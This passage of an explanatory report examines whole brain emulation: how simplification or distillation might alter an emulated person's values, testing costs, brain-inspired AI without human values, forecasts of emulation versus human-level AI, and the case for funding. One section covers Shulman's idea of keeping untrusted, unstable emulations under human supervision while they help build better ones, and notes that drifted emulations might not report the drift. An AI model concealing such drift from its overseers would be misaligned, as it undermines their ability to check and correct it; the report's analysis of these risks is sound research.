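The LessWrong essay cites several examples besides benzodiazepines. SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, alter emotional processing and behaviour. A difference of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects cognitive style, and lost sleep interferes with the protein production that helps stabilise memories. The author concludes that the rules by which synapses change are sensitive to molecular detail. An emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably be coherent and recognisable, but its learning, emotions and personality might differ from the original's, much as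 if the original had taken a drug for a long time.

The essay gives no effect sizes, and its examples do not show how large a modelling error would have to be to matter. The examples also differ from modelling errors because a living brain adjusts to a drug, partly by changing the number of receptors, whereas a simplified model may have left out the processes that make such adjustments. But engineers could correct a wrong constant once they found it.

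The same examples are encouraging about human values in general, because most people who carry such genetic variants or take such drugs remain within the ordinary human range. A modest error might therefore produce a decent person who is slightly different from the one who was scanned. That could be good enough for someone who wants familiar human motives, but it would not be for someone who chose a particular scientist because of her record.

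Asking the emulation how it feels would not establish whether its judgement had changed. It might sincerely report that it felt normal even if its judgement had changed, just as the short sleepers in the study described earlier largely failed to notice their own decline.

### The brain's tolerance of damage

The best argument for simplification is that brains keep working when many of their parts fail. Patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak. Neurons die throughout life, and signals between them often fail. If a person survives all this, much of the detail in a brain model may be unnecessary.

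A reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating the individual transistors. People who recreate old games copy the logic instead. The original post accepts that nobody should need to simulate every protein in a brain, but it doubts that neuroscientists can find the right simplification without first learning how the omitted parts affect behaviour.

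Damage and noise are also kinder to a brain than a simplified model might be. Suppose a neuron receives 2,000 signals of equal strength, and the model gets each one wrong by a random 10%. Most of these errors cancel, and the total is wrong by only about

$$\frac{10\%}{\sqrt{2{,}000}} \approx 0.2\%$$

If the model instead makes every synapse of that type 10% too strong, the total is 10% too high in that neuron and in all the others like it. Random damage resembles the first case, while a drug or a wrong equation for a receptor resembles the second. Random errors cancel less completely in a real brain, where a few strong synapses carry much of the signal, but the difference explains how people can survive losing many brain cells and still be changed by a drug.

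Evidence from patients with brain injuries is also mostly about abilities. Some injuries leave speech and memory intact but make a person impulsive or indifferent to others, so a test of ability can miss a change in character.

Some parts of the brain may tolerate more simplification than others. Byrnes thinks that the cortex and a few other large areas run learning algorithms, while social instincts depend mainly on the hypothalamus and brainstem, small regions deep in the brain. The reply about Pong describes those small regions as a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own function, such as tracking loneliness. If this is right, engineers could keep full detail in the small regions at little cost and simplify the cortex, which has far more neurons.

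That would protect innate drives better than learned values. A person's loyalties and moral beliefs come partly from experience, and Byrnes's theory places learning from experience in the large learning areas. The theory is his own, not a consensus among neuroscientists, and testing it will be slow. According to the same reply, researchers characterise only about ten of those groups of neurons a year, so characterising a few thousand would take centuries at that rate.

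### Distilling a brain or a person

Distillation goes further by replacing part of the emulation with a neural network trained to imitate it. Engineers could train one network for each brain region, using the spikes that enter and leave the region in a detailed emulation. If 86 billion neurons each fired once a second, and only one spike in a thousand carried a bit of new information (a fraction chosen for illustration), the spikes would still provide 86 million bits per second. That is over eight million times the 10 bits per second in a person's outward behaviour.

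A network that replaces one brain region might seem accurate when tested alone but fail once other regions are replaced too. During training, it receives accurate signals from neighbouring regions. Once engineers replace those regions as well, each network receives slightly wrong signals and passes on its own errors. Replacing one region at a time would show where the problems start, but not whether the networks learn as the original regions did, because a month of training data doesn't show how the person changes over ten years.

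Distilling only behaviour discards the most, and it is expensive if an emulation has to supply the examples. At 10 bits per second, an emulation provides 36,000 bits per subjective hour. If that hour costs $19,000 to $57,000, each bit costs about 50 cents to $1.60. One gigabyte would take 25 subjective years and cost roughly $4 billion to $13 billion. A person would also have to live through those years as a source of training data, which is a serious moral concern according to the LessWrong essay.

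A developer could reduce the cost by starting with a language model that has already learned a great deal about people, then training it on only enough examples to capture how this person differs from others. But where the examples ran out, its answers would be guesses, like those of the diary-trained model described earlier. They might be humane and sensible but differ from the answers this person would give.

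Some researchers would skip the detailed emulation and build a model directly from a living subject's data. In *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, Mitelut proposes building precise models from records of both behaviour and brain activity, which might be achievable sooner than recording every neuron. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4* (2023) outlines a mouse version, which would use machine learning to upload the animal's lifetime experience without requiring a full understanding of its neuroscience. The plan assumes a sufficiently good AI model already exists.

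These proposals would be much cheaper to test than a human emulation. Researchers could hold back the last month of a mouse's records, use the model to predict them, and check whether it predicts that mouse better than it predicts the mouse's siblings. Success would show that the model had learned something specific to that mouse. It would provide less evidence about human values, because a mouse cannot explain its reasons.

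The post on net harm argues that every gap a project fills with machine learning weakens its case for safety, because it is easier to train a component to be useful than to make it work as the human one does. The developers would end up with an engineered AI with some human parts, which might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as learning methods that no human brain uses shape its beliefs.

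### Brain-inspired AI without human values

Those parts might also be valuable to someone with no interest in copying people. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom worries that trying to build emulations may lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular brain. Its designers could use the brain's learning methods and leave out whatever makes people care about one another.

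Byrnes thinks the learning algorithms of the cortex are easier to understand than the circuits behind social instincts, and that nearly all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning algorithms. If they succeed first, people will know how to build a capable brain-like AI before they know how to make it compassionate. An emulation needs both kinds of circuit and a scan of a particular person, so he expects brain-like AI to come before emulation.

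If a complete human connectome were already available when scientists worked out the brain's algorithms, emulation might follow almost at once. Byrnes lists several reasons why it could still take years. Engineers could build brain-like AI with artificial substitutes for the parts they did not understand, but they could not use substitutes so freely in an emulation. The best way to run the algorithms on a chip might also require translating a person's memories into a new format, with some loss.

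Secrecy looks like a poor solution. The post on net harm argues that a project large enough to emulate a human would have trouble keeping its methods secret for the many years the work would take. It mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has described the aim as finding the brain's "core algorithm". Such a company would have good reason to use a partial result from an emulation project.

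So far, AI has borrowed little from neuroscience. An appendix to the LessWrong essay, mostly written by Claude, classifies 20 important advances in deep learning and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced two, weakly influenced five and had no meaningful influence on 13. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. These findings are less reassuring about a successful project than about a small research grant, because the post on net harm attributes the lack of borrowing to how little neuroscientists have understood so far.

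The worry is also weaker if machine learning reaches human-level AI without help from brain research. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he expected language models to level off before they could transform the world. If they do not level off, brain research would add less to a danger that already exists.

Mapping may be the safest part of the work. Byrnes compares a map of the cortex to the weights of a trained network, which reveal only indirectly how the network learned. He expects maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem to be much more informative about human drives. He therefore supports connectomics, even though he doubts that emulation will come first. The post on net harm expresses less confidence that maps of the human cortex would be harmless.

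### What assurance would cost

Testing a cheap emulation for obvious faults would cost little. To be 95% confident that the emulation makes a dangerous choice in fewer than one in 10,000 situations, testers need to run about 30,000 situations and see no dangerous choices. If each situation takes a subjective hour and the simplified emulation costs $200 an hour, the test costs $6 million. The result applies only to situations like those tested.

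Slow changes in character are much more expensive to detect. Suppose a score for some trait wanders at random by about $\sigma$ a day, and a flaw in the simplified model also pushes it in one direction by $b$ a day. After $T$ days the push has moved the score by $bT$, while the random part, averaged over $N$ copies, is about $\sigma\sqrt{T/N}$. For the push to be three times as large as the random part,

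$$N \times T \geq \left(\frac{3\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

If the push is a twentieth of the daily variation, this comes to 3,600 days of emulated life, or about ten years. The flaw would be invisible in one copy over a single week but could turn that copy into a different person over several decades.

Testers also need to know how the original would have changed. Scanning has destroyed that brain, so the closest substitute is a more detailed emulation made from the same scan. The prices of $19,000 to $57,000 already assume moderate pruning, so they don't apply to a test of whether pruning is safe. An unpruned emulation would cost about $33,000 to $100,000 per subjective hour, or $2.9 billion to $8.6 billion for ten years. The simplified copy, at $200 an hour, would add only $17 million. Both runs would have to be even longer to account for random variation in the detailed emulation.

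Testing would be a fixed cost that a successful product could absorb. Spread over a billion hours of work, $5 billion of testing would add $5 to the cost of each hour. But every major change to the simplified model might require another test, and results from one person's emulation might not hold for another's.

Under the formula, testers can shorten the test by running more copies. One reference copy would take between 2.7 and 8.2 years to live through the ten years. About 514 copies could each live through a week and finish within days, but unpruned copies would occupy nearly 23 million H100s, more than half the world's forecast stock at the end of 2026. A week-long test would also miss any fault that appears only with age or long isolation.

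Companies in a race would be tempted to skip most of this. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) expects that productive but unstable emulations may come first. They might resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" that developers have gradually altered to work better. A company or country that waited for a trustworthy version could lose an enormous competitive advantage.

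He suggests keeping the untrusted emulations under human supervision and having them help develop better ones. He thinks this could speed up research a great deal, although the supervisors would limit the pace. At the speeds and prices calculated for 2026 hardware, the gain would be much smaller. An emulation that needs constant checking would also lose much of its advantage over engineered AI, which people can already supervise for far less money.

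## Forecasts and expert judgement: which comes first, and whether emulation would be adopted

Published forecasts for the first human emulation run from the late 2040s into the next century, and most forecasts made in 2026 put human-level AI earlier. Emulation would therefore probably arrive in an economy where AI already does much of the mental work, and buyers of emulations would have to want something AI cannot supply.

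### Dates for the first human emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, calculated a range of dates by repeating the same calculation 100,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run drew:

- a level of detail from the 2008 roadmap, centred on electrophysiology, which sets the computing power needed
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- a trend in computing prices, fitted to a random sample of historical data and eventually levelling off
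- a date within 30 years for the start of serious research, then roughly ten years to develop scanning and a much less predictable time to learn how to turn a scan into a working model.

An emulation arrives in a run once the hardware, the scanner and the neuroscience are all ready. Sandberg repeated the exercise with older price data, and again with a price trend that never levels off. The dates below cover only the runs in which an emulation arrives.

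| Computing prices | First quarter of arrivals by | Half by | Three quarters by | Runs with no emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| Older data, levelling off | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential improvement | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

Counting the failures lowers the chance of an emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40% in the main version. With the older data, the chance never reaches 50%.

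The steady trend gives the latest dates because it follows the slow long-run average, while the curves that eventually level off initially continue the faster progress made after 2000. Some of these curves continue it much too far. One dollar buys about $3 \times 10^{52}$ instructions per second at the top of the main version's 90% range for 2100. That would require a perfectly efficient computer with a mass of at least 300 kilograms, according to a physical limit that Sandberg cites.

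The model also considers only processing power, because Sandberg expected computers to have enough storage many years before they had enough processing power. In the price estimates for 2026 hardware, however, fast memory determines how many chips an emulation needs. Accounting for memory would delay emulation in the runs where hardware arrives last, which are 56% of the successful runs in the main version.

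The first emulation in the model may not be cheap. A $1 billion computer that lasts five years costs about $23,000 an hour, close to the bottom of the range calculated for 2026. If the price fell by a factor of 1.42 a year, it would take another 13 or 14 years to reach a $200 hourly wage. A $1 million computer would cost $23 an hour, and Sandberg treats that budget as roughly the point where emulations compete with people. In 35% of the successful runs, neuroscience is the last requirement to be met. Hardware has had longer to improve by then, so $1 million may pay for many emulations from the start.

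Schons bases the dates in his Asimov Press essay on interviews with researchers and on technological trends. He expects an accurate emulation of a small animal, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he suggests the 2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human, and calls these estimates optimistic. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the latest human date in the late 2090s. His human forecast is for a generic brain, not a copy of a particular person's.

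Metaculus is a website that collects predictions from the public. In October 2025, the 173 forecasters who had answered its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) gave a median date of November 2073.

### Whether AI comes first

Forecasts for AI differ partly because they use different definitions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records).

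Metaculus users forecast much earlier dates. In July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system", which must meet a harder standard, in October 2032.

The AI Futures group also expects fast progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time of AI's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from about 12 hours in February 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours in the second half of 2028. This is a simple extrapolation for tasks that AI completes half the time, and an AI with a 2,000-hour horizon might still fall well short of the institute's definition.

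If the slower forecasts for human-level AI are right, emulation has a real chance of coming first. With AI arriving in 2050, emulation would come first in slightly under a quarter of the successful runs in the main version of Sandberg's model, or nearly a fifth of all runs. With AI arriving in 2032, it would come first in almost none, since only 2.4% of emulation arrivals come before 2040.

Forecasters asked whether emulation or AI will come first give emulation very little chance. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* stood at 1.5%, with 429 forecasters. The rules, given under *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, require the emulated person to be functioning, lasting and sane, and void the question if neither emulation nor human-level AI exists by 2060. The 1.5% therefore excludes futures in which AI develops slowly, where emulation has its best chance.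 A separate Metaculus question, on whether mind uploading will happen before AGI, stood at 0.5% in July 2026, with 92 forecasters.

A comment on the prediction market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* gives a reason to doubt that emulation could win even a slow race against AI. Nobody designed neurons to have tidy inputs and outputs, so they probably affect one another through many side channels that an emulation would have to reproduce. To win, the emulation's builders would need to check all of these channels before anyone used the same knowledge to build a different brain-inspired AI.

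### How much weight the dates can bear

These forecasts are less independent than they look. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* relies mainly on the 2025 report that Schons led, and quotes his dates. Schons thanks Sandberg, among others, for help with his essay. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation, so forecasters who want expert advice will usually consult the same small group. People who choose to work on emulation may also be more hopeful about it than other neuroscientists.

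Sandberg described his own inputs as guesses to be taken "with a great deal of salt". He could compare scanning with other large engineering projects, such as the Human Genome Project, but he had no comparison for the neuroscience, because nobody can tell what kind of problem it is until they have largely solved it.

Public forecasts draw on more people but give them little reason to be careful. The Metaculus question on the first emulation may stay open until 2300, so few of today's forecasters can expect to learn their score. Forecasts from small groups also change a lot. Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019) asks for the largest number of people uploaded in any five-year period. The median forecast was about 177,000 in January 2025, with 51 forecasters, and 94,000 by October, with 52.

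Some of the forecasts are hard to believe. Traders on the play-money market *Full digitization (not necessarily emulation) of a human brain by 2035* gave a 34% chance that a scan would capture over 90% of the synapses and the type of each cell by that date. Such a scan would cost billions of dollars even with microscopes that do not exist yet, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain.

Past forecasts have been poor, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The 2008 roadmap's supercomputer dates were far too early, but mapping costs have fallen faster than many people expected. Schons found emulation absurd in 2023 but has since come to think his readers may live to see it. In AI, the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

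The near-term forecasts are more useful because they can be checked soon. A US government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for scanning a whole one by 2033. If those dates slip, or if no convincing fly or fish emulation exists by the mid-2030s, Schons's forecast for human emulation should be pushed later.

### Whether advanced AI would speed emulation up

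Emulation could arrive earlier than all the dates above if AI takes over the research. AI could trace neurons, design experiments and write simulation software, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long the physical steps would take with superintelligent help.

| Step | Months | Why it takes time |
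|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons behave and change | 3–12 | Each batch of cells takes 1–3 months to mature, and at least two batches are likely |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 | Each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scan a human | 2–4 | Chemical preparation takes weeks, and imaging depends on the number of microscopes |

The steps mostly have to be done in order. A mouse emulation is of little use without rules for its neurons, and nobody should scan a volunteer until the mouse emulation works. The times in the table add up to 7 to 20 months. The essay gives about six months as the very optimistic case and more than a year as the realistic one. Better molecular simulations could replace most of the experiments on living cells, though researchers would still want one batch of experiments to check the results.

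Even a year looks optimistic. Scanning a human brain takes about 16,000 microscope-years with the faster expansion microscopes, so finishing in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. They would cost $8 billion to $24 billion, at $175,000 to $250,000 each. Manufacturers now make a few hundred similar research microscopes a year. The author expects factories to build the microscopes while the cell experiments run, which would mean raising output more than a hundredfold within months.

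The mouse test also lasts only a few months. That could be long enough to detect an emulation's failure to learn, but not a slow change in temperament that would take years to appear in a person. Testing monkeys too would add another round of scanning and corrections.

In his Asimov Press essay, Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up individual steps, because dozens of stages depend on one another and some laboratory skills take years to learn. Amdahl's law, the formula for dividing work among copies, also applies here. If a tenth of a 25-year programme is unavoidable waiting, even infinitely fast thinking cannot shorten it to less than two and a half years. The disagreement is mostly about the size of that fraction, which nobody has measured.

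In November 2025, 76 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance of a yes to the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024). This doesn't directly contradict the estimate of a year or so, because that estimate assumes that somebody spends around $10 billion and that most things go well, whereas the forecasters also had to consider whether anyone would attempt it.

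Faster research would not make emulation much more competitive. AI good enough to finish decades of neuroscience in a year could presumably do most of the work that people want emulations for. It might make emulations cheaper by finding details that the brain model can safely omit, but developers would also use it to build better AI.

### Who would still use a costlier emulation

A halt on developing other AI would help emulation most, but the benefit would be limited. If governments stopped companies from developing stronger AI but let them keep selling existing models, those models would still do routine work for far less than emulations, and living people would also remain cheaper. Emulations would gain an advantage mainly in work that needed more speed, or more copies of a trusted person, than living people could provide.

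Hardware would limit the number of emulations. If each needed 20,000 H100s, the world stock forecast for the end of 2026 could run 2,000 of them, with no capacity left for anything else. One percent of that stock could run 20, at a total cost of $7 billion a year. Societies frightened enough to halt AI could probably afford that, but it is harder to say what 20 emulations could do that a few thousand well-chosen people could not.

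A law requiring a human to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal, would by itself create little demand for emulations. A living judge meets the requirement for far less money, and no court has had to decide whether an emulation counts as human. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* likewise argues that adding emulations to oversight bodies would bring little extra legitimacy when living people with AI tools are available.

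Personal demand is different because people who hope to survive as emulations need their own minds emulated, and a cheaper language model is no substitute. The October 2025 forecast of 94,000 uploads in five years had quartiles of 649 and 17 million, a range too wide to indicate much about the size of this market. Running 94,000 emulations at once would take about 47 times the number of H100s forecast for the end of 2026.

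These customers could, however, pay for a scan and stay switched off until hardware became cheaper. Keeping a moderately pruned emulation's 2 petabytes in ordinary cloud storage costs about $40,000 a month, which is what the LessWrong essay estimates for one hour of running it. Demand for scans might therefore appear long before much demand for running time.

Forecasts of the running cost are no more certain. As of June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* was $5,306 per subjective hour, with quartiles of $90 and $236,000, from 41 people. That range runs from well below a senior worker's wage to far more than any employer would pay.

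Scientific uses could be affordable even at a high hourly price because they need few hours. A thousand subjective hours would cost $19 million to $57 million at the prices calculated for 2026, which a large research programme could afford. Schons wants emulations for experiments that are hard to do in living brains, including research on mental illness and consciousness. Much of this research could start with animal emulations. He estimates that the simplest model of a whole mouse brain would run on about 20 graphics processors, which would rent for around $55 an hour at H100 prices.

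Studying human values is a weaker scientific use of emulation, according to the LessWrong essay. One emulated person might not be representative, and each additional one would require another fatal scan. Researchers can already interview living people and study language models trained on human writing. An emulation could show how one person's views develop over centuries of reflection, but this behaviour would also be the hardest to check.

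### Whether to pay for the research now

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that the case for funding emulation is strongest in a world that has halted AI development and needs emulations before the halt collapses. It gives a 10% chance that emulations offer a safety benefit unavailable at lower cost by other means and, if they do, a 10% chance that a halt is politically possible. The chance of both is therefore 1%.

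The research also has to arrive at the right moment. If a halt has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, emulations take $T$ months to build and earlier research saves $\Delta$ months, then the chance that the saving makes the difference is roughly

$$h\Delta\, e^{-hT}$$

A stable halt makes the saving unnecessary, and a very fragile one collapses too soon for it to help. The author assumes that emulations take 12 months and that $100 million spent now saves 0.3 months, because advanced AI would soon redo most of today's work. The chance is then at most 0.9%, when a halt lasts a year on average. The author lowers it to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal, and assumes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by ten percentage points:

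$$1\% \times 0.3\% \times 10\% = 0.0003\%$$

So $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. The two 10% figures are judgements not based on data, and raising both to 50% would multiply the result by 25. The usefulness figure depends on whether a copied person is more trustworthy than well-tested AI, which nobody can test yet, and the chance of a halt depends on governments.

The 0.3-month figure matters just as much, and it depends on the assumption that AI capable of finishing the neuroscience already exists when the halt begins. Some supporters of a halt want it to begin earlier, and hope to use the time to develop uploading or other ways of making people more capable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that emulation then took 20 years and early funding saved one of them. The chance that the funding made the difference would peak at 1.8%, six times the author's figure,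 but only if the halt could be expected to last about 20 years.

Small grants look better than large ones even on the original numbers. The author estimates that $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million, so each dollar would do five times as much good, which might be enough to justify the smaller grant. 80,000 Hours thinks it may be extremely valuable to study whether people should work on emulation, and knew of nobody studying that question full time.

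Opponents think even a well-run project could do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* compares emulation research with AI safety research on early forms of AGI, which in its author's view sped up AI without working out how to make AGI safe. It argues that AI developers would likewise get partial emulations first, and that if a project kept its results secret, its members would be too isolated to solve the safety problem. In the LessWrong discussion, the author opposes only neuroscience that noticeably erodes the "security-through-obscurity" protecting the brain's methods.

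Schons proposes spending about $100 million on complete recordings and scans of several small animals, so that researchers can find out by experiment which biological details an emulation needs. The results would be useful to neuroscience even if nobody ever emulated a person, and they would improve estimates of what a human emulation would cost. His case for funding therefore does not depend on a halt or a safety benefit.
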